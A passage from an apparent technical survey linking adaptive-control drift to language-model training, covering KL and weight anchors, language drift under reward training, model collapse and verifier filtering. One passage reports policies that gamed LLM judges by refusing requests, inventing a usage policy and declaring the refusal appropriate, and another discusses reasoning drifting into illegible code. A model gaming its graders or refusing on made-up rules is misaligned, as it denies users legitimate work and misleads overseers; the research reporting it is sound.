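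But with $v = 0$, the leaky rule leaves a deviation that the original rule would bring to zero. Whenever $x$ is very small, $k$ decays below 1 and the plant becomes unstable again. The system comes to rest only at $k = 1$ and $x^2 = 0.01$, which leaves an error of 0.1. A weaker pull of $s = 0.0001$ cuts this error to 0.01, but the gain then climbs to about 22 when $v = 1$. In general the error is $\sqrt{sa}$, which the engineer cannot calculate in advance because $a$ is unknown. Karafyllis and Krstic regard this as the method's main weakness.

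Some variants apply leakage only when necessary. *Regret Analysis* (2025) proves that all signals stay bounded under a bounded disturbance for a rule that switches leakage on when the estimate leaves a region known to contain the true parameter. Another variant multiplies the leakage by the size of the error. But neither variant supplies the missing information. Cao and colleagues note that without persistent excitation, adaptive systems can show bursting, with or without leakage.

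A *dead zone* stops learning when the error is small. If the scalar rule ignores deviations of 0.1 or less, then with $v = 1$ the gain rises until $x$ reaches 0.1 and stops there, at $k = 11$. With $v = 0$ the deviation still goes to zero. However, the controller accepts any error inside the zone. In the scalar example a higher gain always shrinks the effect of the disturbance, so a zone of any width eventually stops the drift. An estimator that only predicts a signal cannot reduce the effect of the noise this way, so its dead zone usually has to be wider than the largest disturbance, and the designer has to know how large that is. Karafyllis and Krstic (2023), in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain*, combined a dead zone with a single adjustable gain and extra nonlinear damping. For one class of systems, their controller brings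 the deviation down to a level that the engineer chooses, without known bounds on the disturbance or the parameters.

*Projection* keeps the parameters inside a set that the engineer chooses beforehand. If $k$ may not exceed 5, then with $v = 1$ it stops at 5 and the deviation settles at 0.25. But if $a$ is 6, no permitted gain stabilises the plant and the deviation grows without limit. The engineer therefore has to know a set that contains a workable setting. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection stopped the drift in experiments, but that there was no well-defined procedure for choosing the bound. It suggests running several experiments without projection to see how far the parameters move.

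The table gives the results for $a = g = 1$.

| Learning rule | Final gain, $v = 1$ | Final error, $v = 1$ | Final error, $v = 0$ | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No limit | Tends to 0 | 0 | Unbounded drift |
| Leakage, $s = 0.01$ | 5.3 | 0.23 | 0.1 | An error remains even without a disturbance |
| Dead zone, width 0.1 | 11 | 0.1 | 0 | Errors inside the zone go uncorrected |
| Projection, $k \le 5$ | 5 | 0.25 | 0 | Fails if no workable gain lies below the limit |

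### Anchors in language-model training

Machine learning has closely related methods for all three repairs. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) points out that leakage has the same form as L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the weights. It compares dead zones to early stopping, where training ends once the error on separate test data starts to rise, and projection to projected gradient descent, which returns the weights to a permitted set after every step. The algebraic match between leakage and L2 regularisation is exact. Early stopping matches dead zones less closely because it relies on data not used in training, whereas a dead zone depends only on the error inside the loop.

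A *weight anchor* is leakage towards a saved set of weights $\theta_0$ instead of towards zero. It subtracts $\frac{\sigma}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ from the training objective, where $\theta$ is the current weights and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the pull. A KL penalty is leakage applied to the model's outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is usually meant to keep a policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward, which it may do if it maximises that reward alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. This second benefit is less certain in a self-grading loop because the grader may be changing too.

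Both anchors guarantee bounded movement. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the trained policy does at least as well on the penalised objective as the starting policy. Its gain in reward is at most 1, so the penalty it pays is also at most 1. Hence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{1}{\tau} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|\theta - \theta_0\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\sigma}},$$

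depending on which anchor the training uses. The argument works for any reward, including one that favours wrong answers.

For this reason an anchor cannot guarantee correctness. If a model is right half the time on some question, and training keeps the KL divergence from this starting policy to at most 0.1, its accuracy can end up anywhere from 28% to 72%. The anchor sets the width of this range, and the grader determines whether accuracy rises or falls within it. An anchor also has a drawback similar to that of leakage. As in the voting example, it limits the benefit of correct grades as much as the damage from wrong ones.

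A weak KL penalty may barely constrain the policy. If training exactly maximises the penalised objective, the odds of a rewarded answer grow by the factor $e^{1/\tau}$ from the voting example, which is about 22,000 for $\tau = 0.1$. An answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time could then rise above 99%. This figure is only a guide, because practical algorithms rescale rewards and stop before reaching the optimum, but it shows that including a KL penalty in a training recipe is not enough to ensure that the policy is tightly constrained.

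A KL penalty constrains the model's answers only on the training prompts, so it does not resist a weight change that leaves those answers the same but alters the answers to other prompts. A weight anchor resists changes in every direction, including those the data do not constrain, but it also resists useful changes. By analogy with the control results, weight anchors would protect better against drift in unconstrained directions, and KL penalties would protect better against drift in behaviour that the prompts cover.

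*Clipping* limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move. It takes the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the samples, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a set range. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a range of 0.8 to 1.3 for training its judges. If every round raised a token's probability by the full factor of 1.3, a token with a probability of one in a million could approach certainty in about 53 rounds. Clipping is therefore closer to the normalisation that keeps batch controllers from overshooting than to leakage or projection.

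A moving anchor has a similar limitation. If the latest policy becomes the new reference after each round, the odds can change by a factor of $e^{n/\tau}$ over $n$ rounds, so the total movement has no fixed bound. But moving the anchor can still work well in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares such resets with a fixed reference whose penalty weakens from round to round. In theory both schemes lead to the same policy in each round, but the resets gave better results. The paper attributes this to each reset keeping the policy close to the good region found in the previous round, which a weakening penalty does not ensure.

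*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that performance drops substantially when training omits both the KL penalty and the resets. The method gradually moves a model's reasoning into another language, so the policy has to move far from its starting point, and a fixed reference point would hold it back. Because the experiment removed both components together, it does not show how much each contributed.

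### Drift in models trained with rewards

Liu and colleagues found a close counterpart to the controller whose error shrinks while its gain keeps growing. They trained small language models as judges, using scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard, and then used these judges to train policies. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, the policies earned rising rewards from the judge they were trained against, while their gold-standard scores began to fall. Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty by default because they had not seen one improve performance. The judges were separate models that stayed fixed during policy training. A self-grading loop may be harder to keep stable because its grader can change as well.

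When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the gold-standard scores also rose, because the policies had learned to deceive both the training judge and the gold-standard judge. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. One 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In the scalar example, the error would have appeared to shrink even to an operator with a second instrument.

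A grader can also give its maximum score to text that has drifted badly. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer* describes a response by M-Thinker, an earlier model, to a Thai mathematics question. The response mixed English and Chinese throughout, but its final answer was correct and the language detector rated it as Thai with a probability above 0.999999.

The most direct study of drift under reward training dates from October 2026. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, consider models that write out their reasoning and then earn a reward if the final answer matches a known correct one. They define *language drift* as

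$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right],$$

the average divergence between the reasoning and answers that people would write and those that the model writes. They prove that reward training allows this quantity to grow without limit, while supervised training, in which the model imitates written examples, keeps it below a fixed bound.

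The reason resembles the example in which the data fixed only the ratio of two parameters. The reward depends only on the answer, so a model could start reasoning in a private code that led to the same answers and lose no reward. Supervised examples also constrain the wording of the reasoning. The grader in this setting is external and always right, so correct grades alone do not prevent drift in anything they don't measure.

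Sullivan and Koller also prove that for any limit on drift, there is a looser limit under which the best possible model earns more reward. They conclude that developers cannot keep a model's reasoning readable without losing some performance at the frontier.

That conclusion seems stronger than the theorem supports. The definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so growing more certain of the right answer counts as drift. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model that is right 99.9% of the time then has a drift of about 0.37, even if its reasoning reads exactly as a person's would, and a model that is always right has infinite drift. Capping drift at 0.37 in this case would limit accuracy to 99.9%. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they have not established how steep the trade-off is, and they did not test this theorem experimentally. Their reply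 on the definition is that, on tasks people usually get wrong, a model that pairs typical human reasoning with correct answers must be using the words in a different sense.

The result also does not carry over directly to the usual KL penalty, which measures the divergence in the opposite order. In that order, moving all the probability onto correct answers can produce a divergence of only $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the reference policy's accuracy. This is about 0.1 if the reference is right 90% of the time and about 6.9 if it is right once in a thousand attempts. A limit on drift therefore restricts improvement little on problems the model can already solve, but may restrict it a great deal on problems where the model almost never succeeds.

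Sullivan and Koller's experiments fit this pattern. They trained each of three base models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics five times with rewards and five times with supervised examples. They measured drift indirectly, by giving other models part of the written reasoning without the question and checking how often those models could guess the answer that followed. For the Llama and Gemma models, which could solve very few of the problems before training, reward training produced less readable reasoning than supervised training did, even at similar accuracy. For Qwen, which could already solve many of them, readability barely differed between the two methods. Three small models and one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule about new tasks. The drift was also milder than the illegible reasoning sometimes seen in frontier models.

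Drift of this kind may be partly useful. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of frontier models' reasoning considerably reduced performance. They also cite the developers of DeepSeek-R1, who found that penalizing language mixing made the reasoning more readable but somewhat less accurate. An anchor strong enough to stop the drift could therefore remove some of what the model had learned. The scalar controller differs because its extra gain came only from the disturbance.

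The direction of the drift appears to be largely random. Reward-trained Llama models that differed only in their random seed were worse at following each other's reasoning than supervised ones were, and the same held for Gemma. This would be expected if noise moves the models in directions that the reward does not constrain. A grader copied from the same training run, however, would probably drift together with the policy and still be able to follow its text, so the grades would not reveal the change.

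## Model collapse when models retrain without grading

Chance alone can change a model greatly, and a loop with no grader is the simplest example. Developers fit a model to data, sample new data from it, fit the next model to those samples, and repeat. No score favours one output over another, so any damage comes from the repeated sampling and fitting. *Model collapse* is the loss of accuracy and variety that can build up over generations of this process.

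### A bell curve that copies itself

Suppose real data follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The first model is a Gaussian fitted to $n$ numbers drawn from the real data, and each later model is a Gaussian fitted to $n$ numbers drawn from the model before it. The maximum-likelihood fit, which makes the sample as probable as possible, uses the sample's average as the mean and the average squared distance from that average as the variance.

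Let the current model have mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The average of $n$ draws misses $\mu_t$ by chance, with an expected squared error of $\sigma_t^2/n$. The draws also lie slightly closer to their own average than to $\mu_t$, and their expected squared distance falls by exactly the same amount. So

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t)^2\big] = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_{t+1}^2\big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\sigma_t^2.$$

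With $n = 100$, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation, and about 37% is left after 100 generations. A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average, and in a typical run only about 13% is left. The mean follows a random walk, since each step starts where the last one ended and nothing corrects the drift. The expected variance and the expected squared error of the mean always add up to 1, so the mean is typically off by about 0.8 after 100 generations, compared with 0.1 after the first fit.

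Both changes vanish as $n$ grows. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, each model is identical to the one before it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, likewise argue that a language model that imitates itself exactly reproduces the same distribution, and that movement caused by finite sampling has no built-in direction towards improvement. In the recursion $e_{t+1} = a\,e_t$, exact copying means $a = 1$. Existing errors then neither die out nor grow, but finite sampling adds a new disturbance in every generation, and each disturbance persists.

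The copying is exact only if developers sample at the model's own probabilities. Lowering the *temperature*, a common setting that favours likely outputs, shifts the distribution towards those outputs in each round, in addition to the random noise from sampling. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier theorem showing that, without fresh data, the distribution in such loops ends up either mostly concentrated on a few outcomes or nearly uniform across all of them, with high probability.

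Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the time a Gaussian takes to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. They also studied a language model that is just a list of word frequencies. By their formula, a word that appears once in the original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, while a word that appears a hundred times is almost certain to survive. A lost word never returns, because the next model gives it a probability of zero.

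Real language models give every token some probability, so they do not forget in quite this way. But the result suggests that how often a particular thing occurs in a dataset matters more than the dataset's total size. Even in trillions of training tokens, some facts may appear only once or twice.

### The 2024 language-model experiment

Model collapse became widely known through *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2024. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each 64-token block of the training text and had it write the next 64 tokens. These continuations formed a synthetic dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation of the model.

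*Perplexity* is lower when a model predicts real text better. On the original test set, it rose from about 20 to 28 when models retrained without any of the original data. When a random 10% of the original data was mixed into every generation, performance fell only slightly. By the ninth generation of one run, the model continued a passage about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

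Shumailov and colleagues expected rare cases to disappear first, since an event with a probability below $1/M$ appears less than once, on average, in a sample of $M$. As expected, later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability. But they also produced some text that the first model would almost never have produced, which finite sampling alone doesn't explain. Shumailov and colleagues also attribute collapse to models that cannot represent the data exactly and to training procedures that do not find the best fit.

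OPT-125m is a small model, and even its degraded versions had far lower perplexity than the 115 it scored before fine-tuning. Shumailov and colleagues also generated text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations instead of sampling at random. This choice probably caused part of the loss of rare text.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

In both the Gaussian example and the main Wikipedia experiment, each generation's data replaced the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that this is unrealistic, because text on the internet accumulates. (They were responding to earlier work, including a 2023 preprint by Shumailov's group.) They analysed linear regression, in which each model relabels the same inputs with its own predictions plus noise. For the model at generation $n$, with $T$ examples per generation,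 $d$ input dimensions and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected test error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n \;\;\text{(replace)}, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\;\text{(accumulate)}.$$

The result for replacement comes from earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. If data accumulate, generation $i$ contributes only $1/i$ of the dataset, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ times the first model's squared error. The total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times that error. After ten generations, the squared error is 10 times the first model's if data are replaced and 1.55 times if they accumulate.

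The Gaussian example behaves the same way. At generation $t$, the newest batch moves the overall mean only $1/t$ as far, and the expected variance shrinks by the factor $1 - 1/(nt^2)$ instead of $1 - 1/n$. The product of all these factors is

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}},$$

a limit that Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, credit to Joshua Kazdan and colleagues. For $n = 100$ it is 0.98, so the model keeps 98% of its variance forever.

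Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic. The error rose over the generations when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. Accumulation worked less well for an image model trained on faces. Its error still rose slowly, and it stopped generating details such as glasses.

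Accumulation also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the dataset grew at the same rate but contained only synthetic text from the latest model. Performance still declined, though more slowly. In the regression, the error then grows like $\log n$, because generation $i$ contributes noise proportional to $1/i$, and the sum of these terms diverges. The sum would be finite if the number of samples grew a little faster than linearly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats recursive training as a random walk of the parameters. According to Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, its condition for unbiased estimators is that the number of samples grows on the order of $t^{1+s}$ with $s > 0$, which soon becomes expensive.

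*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), one of several replies, shows that if a fixed share $p$ of the training data is synthetic and of low quality, a linear model's error cannot fall below a floor proportional to $p^2$, however much data developers add. This is consistent with the bound for accumulation, because the synthetic data here come from a fixed, inferior source, and "collapse" means that extra data stop helping, not that the error grows without limit.

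Differences in definition explain much of the dispute. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, two groups looked at the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other disagreed because it had stopped rising.

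Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the Gaussian theorem in the *Nature* paper, which uses a slightly different variance estimate from the one above. Under the theorem, the variance goes to zero and the expected distance from the true distribution grows without limit. They show that the distance grows because the mean wanders, not because rare cases are lost. They conclude that the most catastrophic predictions assume developers delete all their old data, but that the loss of rare data is a real threat. Two of the four authors had also worked on the 2024 accumulation paper, so they are partly restating their side of the dispute, but their point about definitions seems right.

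*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) is probably the most informative reply. Barzilai and Shamir prove that accumulating data keeps maximum-likelihood models close to the truth even as the real share of the data approaches zero, provided that the models meet certain smoothness conditions and the sample size per generation grows at least slowly with the number of generations. They also construct model families that violate the smoothness conditions. In one, the first model is excellent but the second is badly wrong with constant probability, even though the training set still contains all the original data. They think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately, but do not prove this.

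In theory, it now looks largely settled that keeping old data bounds the error for well-behaved models and that replacing it does not. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens both results for linear regression, proving that the error diverges with probability one under replacement and has a bounded expectation under accumulation. Work from 2026 has mostly looked for settings where accumulation is not enough. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies a step before model fitting, in which a program ranks thousands of variables and keeps the most relevant. If model-made labels have reversed the ranking, a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong ranking.

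The practical harm from this is less clear. In language-model experiments, *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found that models trained on a constant mixture of real and synthetic text stayed worse than models trained on real text alone, especially when the synthetic share was large. But training on high-quality synthetic text first and then on a fixed amount of real text gave better results than training on the real text alone. The order of the data and the quality of the model that generates the synthetic text may therefore matter as much as the proportions.

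### How fresh real data create a pull towards the truth

Accumulation limits the damage but brings no improvement. In the Gaussian example with $n = 100$, the squared error of the mean rises from 0.01 in the first generation to about 0.016. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) argues that improvement requires new information from the true distribution.

Suppose that each of the $n$ training points comes from the real distribution with probability $\alpha$ and from the latest model otherwise. If the current mean is off by $\mu_t$, the average of the new data is off by $(1-\alpha)\mu_t$ plus noise. The multiplier in the recursion is now $1-\alpha$ instead of 1, and old errors die out. The expected squared error $R_t$ of the mean follows

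$$R_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)(1-\alpha)^2 R_t,$$

which settles at

$$R_\infty = \frac{1/n}{1-(1-1/n)(1-\alpha)^2}.$$

Bakshi and Chakraborty prove this recursion for a simple next-token model, and the same algebra holds for the Gaussian mean. The table gives the long-run results for $n = 100$.

| Training data in each generation | Expected variance | Typical error of the mean |
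|---|---|---|
| Latest model's samples only | 0 | 1.00 |
| Latest model's samples, 1% fresh real data | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Latest model's samples, 10% fresh real data | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| All past data, no fresh real data | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Fresh real data only | 0.99 | 0.10 |

When the share of real data, $\alpha$, is small, $R_\infty$ is roughly $1/(1+2k)$, where $k = n\alpha$ is the average number of real points per generation. One real point per generation is enough to stop the variance from vanishing, whether there are a hundred other points or a million. Fresh data thus play the same role as persistent excitation does for a controller. The 10% of original data in the *Nature* experiment had a slightly different effect. It came from a fixed dataset, so it would have pulled the model towards that dataset, including any flaws in it.

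The share of real data can even shrink to zero if it shrinks slowly enough. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that the error vanishes if the shares $\alpha_t$ add up to infinity and the sample sizes $n_t$ grow fast enough that $\sum 1/n_t < \infty$. For example, the real share could fall like $1/t$ while the sample size grows like $t^2$. These conditions resemble the step-size rule for averaging out noise, which requires the corrections to add up to infinity while the total noise stays finite.

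Marchi and colleagues reach a much more demanding figure. They are control theorists, and they write the loop as a differential equation,

$$\dot\theta = \tau(\theta) - \theta + \mu(\theta_0 - \theta) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta$ is the model's distribution, $\tau$ the effect of temperature, $\theta_0$ the human distribution, $\mu$ the ratio of human to synthetic data and $\varepsilon$ the training error. With exact copying, $\tau(\theta) = \theta$ and only the pull towards $\theta_0$ and the disturbance remain.

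They point out that earlier guarantees used a distance measure that becomes uninformative when there are many possible outcomes. Two distributions over 50,000 tokens can have no token in common and still be only 0.009 apart in Euclidean distance. With a better measure, their theorem requires a far higher ratio of human to synthetic examples. At normal temperature, if the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a million, it requires more than two trillion human examples for every synthetic one.

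The theorem proves only that this ratio of human data is sufficient, although Marchi and colleagues present it as the amount required. It does not show that models collapse below that ratio, and the Gaussian example is stable with far less human data. The threshold is so high partly because the guarantee must cover even the rarest outcome, which is also where collapse starts.

### Adding an outside filter

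Fresh real data are not the only way to bring in information. A *verifier*, such as a person or a better model, can instead reject bad synthetic samples before the next round of training. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this for linear regression with true parameter $\theta^\star$. Their verifier has its own idea of the parameter, $\theta_c$, and accepts an example $(x, y)$ if

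$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c,$$

where $r$ sets how selective it is and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. It answers only yes or no. Its bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$.

In the short term, the filter trades variance for bias. For a single parameter, and leaving out smaller terms, the squared error after one round (in units of the noise variance) is about

$$\frac{m}{n_1} + b^2 + \frac{m^2}{N},$$

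where $N$ measures the amount of real data behind the first model, $n_1$ is the number of accepted synthetic examples, $m < 1$ reflects how much variance the filter removes, and $b$ is the error caused by the verifier's bias. The first model's error is $1/N$. With $N = 100$, $n_1 = 1{,}000$, $m = 0.8$ and an unbiased verifier, the error falls from 0.01 to 0.0072. A small bias of $b = 0.03$ raises the result only to 0.0081, so filtering still helps. But if the first model already had $N = 10{,}000$, its error would be 0.0001, and the same bias alone would add nine times that. A verifier that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one.

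In the long run, the verifier's bias determines where the model ends up. Yi and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the expected distance from the verifier's value, $\theta_c$, by at most some $\rho < 1$, apart from sampling noise, and that the model converges to $\theta_c$ if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The verifier's selectivity affects how fast the model converges, but not the value it converges to. Suppose the true value is 0, $\theta_c$ is −0.3, the first estimate is 1 and $\rho = 0.8$. The estimate moves to 0.74 after one round and is within 0.05 of the true value after six. It then passes the true value and settles at −0.3, so a developer who stopped after six rounds would see only the improvement.

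Yi and colleagues tested the idea on an image generator that started from only 500 pictures of handwritten digits. A verifier trained on 60,000 real pictures kept the most realistic 10% of the output for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.6 for one trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. The verifier had seen 120 times as many real pictures as the generator, and much of the gain came from that extra data.

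They also fine-tuned a 135-million-parameter language model to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose at first and then levelled off, but without filtering they fluctuated around the starting value.

In *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect*, Adapala (2025) tested Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. In each of five generations, the model summarised 100 scientific articles and then trained on its own summaries. With a quality filter, its score for word overlap with reference summaries improved by 6.6%. Without a filter, the score fell by 3.5%, and when Adapala instead discarded the same number of summaries at random, it fell by 4.2%.

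The 6.6% has a different baseline from the other two figures. All three versions started at 0.1746. The filtered one dropped to 0.1638 after the first round and then returned to 0.1746, and the 6.6% is only the increase from that low. Filtering prevented an overall decline but did not raise this score above its starting point. Two other automatic measures rose slightly, and two human raters preferred the filtered model's summaries to the unfiltered model's in a blind comparison of 30.

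The reported confidence intervals also seem too narrow, because with a test set of 50 articles, individual articles' scores would have to be almost identical to produce them. The filter was supposed to let through a small fraction of bad summaries, but if the code followed the published formula, it let through about 83% of them at the scores the model achieved. The study is at best weak evidence that filtering slows decline. It also provides little evidence about self-grading, because the filter compared the model's summaries with reference summaries from outside the loop.

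Yi and colleagues' theorem requires a verifier whose knowledge does not change. If the filter used the model's own current estimate as $\theta_c$, it would reject errors in both directions equally, so the pull would disappear and the multiplier would return to 1, as in plain copying.

Variety would also disappear much faster. Suppose the Gaussian model keeps only the roughly 68% of samples within one standard deviation of its mean. Each generation then multiplies the variance by 0.29, and after five generations 0.2% of the original variance is left. Sampling noise with $n = 100$ would take about 600 generations to reduce the expected variance as much.

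Qiao and colleagues prove that if a filter always prefers samples near a fixed target, the variance of a Gaussian model goes to zero even when new data are added to the old data instead of replacing them. The decline follows a power law, fast at first and then slower. With the one-standard-deviation filter and large samples, about 4% of the variance remains once the dataset holds 100 batches, compared with at least 98% without a filter.

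In their analysis, even a careful filter can reduce variety. For example, a hospital that checks synthetic records against its own patients may reject accurate records of conditions it rarely sees. They propose that several institutions build a joint reference without sharing raw data, which reduced the loss of variety in their experiments.

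## Separating the effect of feedback from the effect of synthetic text

Retraining a model on an earlier model's output might do harm because synthetic text is poor training material, or because of feedback, in which damage to one model degrades the text that trains the next. Most collapse experiments cannot tell these causes apart because both are present in every generation. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) separated them by studying models that update their weights on their own text as they write it. This loop has no grader, so the model learns from everything it writes.

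### Learning while writing

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The model draws on earlier text through attention, which covers recent tokens up to a limit called the attention window. *Test-time training* also updates some of the weights during use. After each stretch of text, the model takes a small training step to predict that stretch better, so information can stay in the weights after the text has left the window. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) introduced TTT-E2E, which prepares a model for these updates during its original training. Luo and colleagues mainly studied this version. With a context of 128K tokens, it was 2.7 times faster than full attention.

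The method works well on long documents written by people. But when the model writes the text, each update changes the model that writes the next passage.

Luo and colleagues divided each 128K-token stream into 128 chunks of 1,024 tokens. A stream began with eight chunks from a book. The model then wrote 105 chunks and took one training step after each. The other 15 chunks were passages from later in the same book, used only as tests. After each test, the researchers restored the weights and the attention state so the test could not influence the stream.

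The measure is the model's loss on these human-written passages, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the *nat*. An increase of 1 nat means that the model gives the correct token about 2.7 times less probability on average. For comparison, the rise in perplexity from 20 to 28 in the 2024 Wikipedia experiment corresponds to 0.34 nats. As a control, an identical model wrote and read its own text but discarded every update from it. The harm is the extra deterioration when the updates are kept:

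$$H = (L_{\text{last}} - L_{\text{first}})_{\text{kept}} - (L_{\text{last}} - L_{\text{first}})_{\text{discarded}}.$$

Keeping the updates raised loss on human text by 3.01 nats in a model with 125 million parameters, 6.00 nats at 760 million and 0.40 nats at 3 billion, and all three 95% intervals exclude zero. The smallest model ended with a perplexity of about 600 on human text, compared with about 30 for its control. The harm built up slowly, and the two versions stayed close for roughly the first 8K tokens of the model's own writing. The three models also differed in training, so the figures do not show whether the harm grows or shrinks with size.

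Luo and colleagues checked whether the failure was specific to TTT-E2E by using Adam, a standard training algorithm, to update some of the existing weights of Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, keeping the updates added 1.23 nats, with an interval from 0.58 to 2.35. At $10^{-5}$, the estimate was 0.03 nats and the interval included zero, so the experiment did not establish any harm. A longer stream might still reveal some, since the damage accumulates. Learning from human text instead improved prediction at both learning rates, by 0.17 and 0.14 nats. One weakness of this replication is that Qwen3-4B's writing was already very repetitive in the control, where 83% of four-token sequences were repeats.

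It is not obvious that such a loop should do any harm. If a model samples text $x$ at exactly its own probabilities $p_W(x)$, the average training step is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_W}\big[\nabla_W \log p_W(x)\big] = \sum_x \nabla_W\, p_W(x) = \nabla_W 1 = 0.$$

This is the counterpart of exact copying in the Gaussian example, where only sampling noise moves the model. But the experiments used the common method of nucleus sampling, which dropped the least likely tokens, those in the last 5% of the probability. The average step then shifts probability towards the remaining tokens. When Luo and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, the harm fell from 3.01 to 1.45 nats, but at the end of the stream the loss was rising faster than under any other setting they tried. Dropping unlikely tokens therefore seems to speed up the failure but not to be necessary for it. The formula applies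 to a tiny step in a fixed context, so it does not imply zero harm over a long stream.

### Tracing the harm to its source

The most important experiment used two copies of the model. A frozen copy wrote all the text, and a second copy learned from it after every chunk. The second copy trained on as much synthetic text as before, but its updates could no longer affect what it read next. Breaking the feedback this way cut the harm by 98.3%, to 0.05 nats, at 125 million parameters and by 98.8%, to 0.07 nats, at 760 million. Synthetic text by itself therefore did little damage in these models. Luo and colleagues did not report this test for the 3-billion-parameter model.

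Feedback had also made the text more repetitive. By the end of the closed loop, 99% of four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 1% in the frozen copy's writing. A model might predict badly because it has just read such text or because it has learned from it. To separate these effects, Luo and colleagues recorded the degraded text and gave it to models that had adapted to different books. Reading the text without learning from it raised the loss on human text by 1.61 nats, while reading and learning from it raised the loss by 3.87 nats. Learning added 2.27 nats, and this damage stays in the weights after the text leaves the attention window. At 3 billion parameters, learning added 0.19 nats.

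To measure the effect of a single update, Luo and colleagues then copied a model just before an update, applied the update to only one copy, and tested both on the next human passage. In a model that had kept all its earlier updates, one more update lowered the loss on the chunk it came from by 0.035 nats and raised the loss on the human passage by 0.038. In a model that had discarded its earlier updates, one update lowered the loss on its own chunk by 0.137 nats and raised the loss on the human passage by only 0.0045. The increase in loss on the human passage also grew as the closed loop ran, from 0.006 nats near the start to 0.113 near the end.

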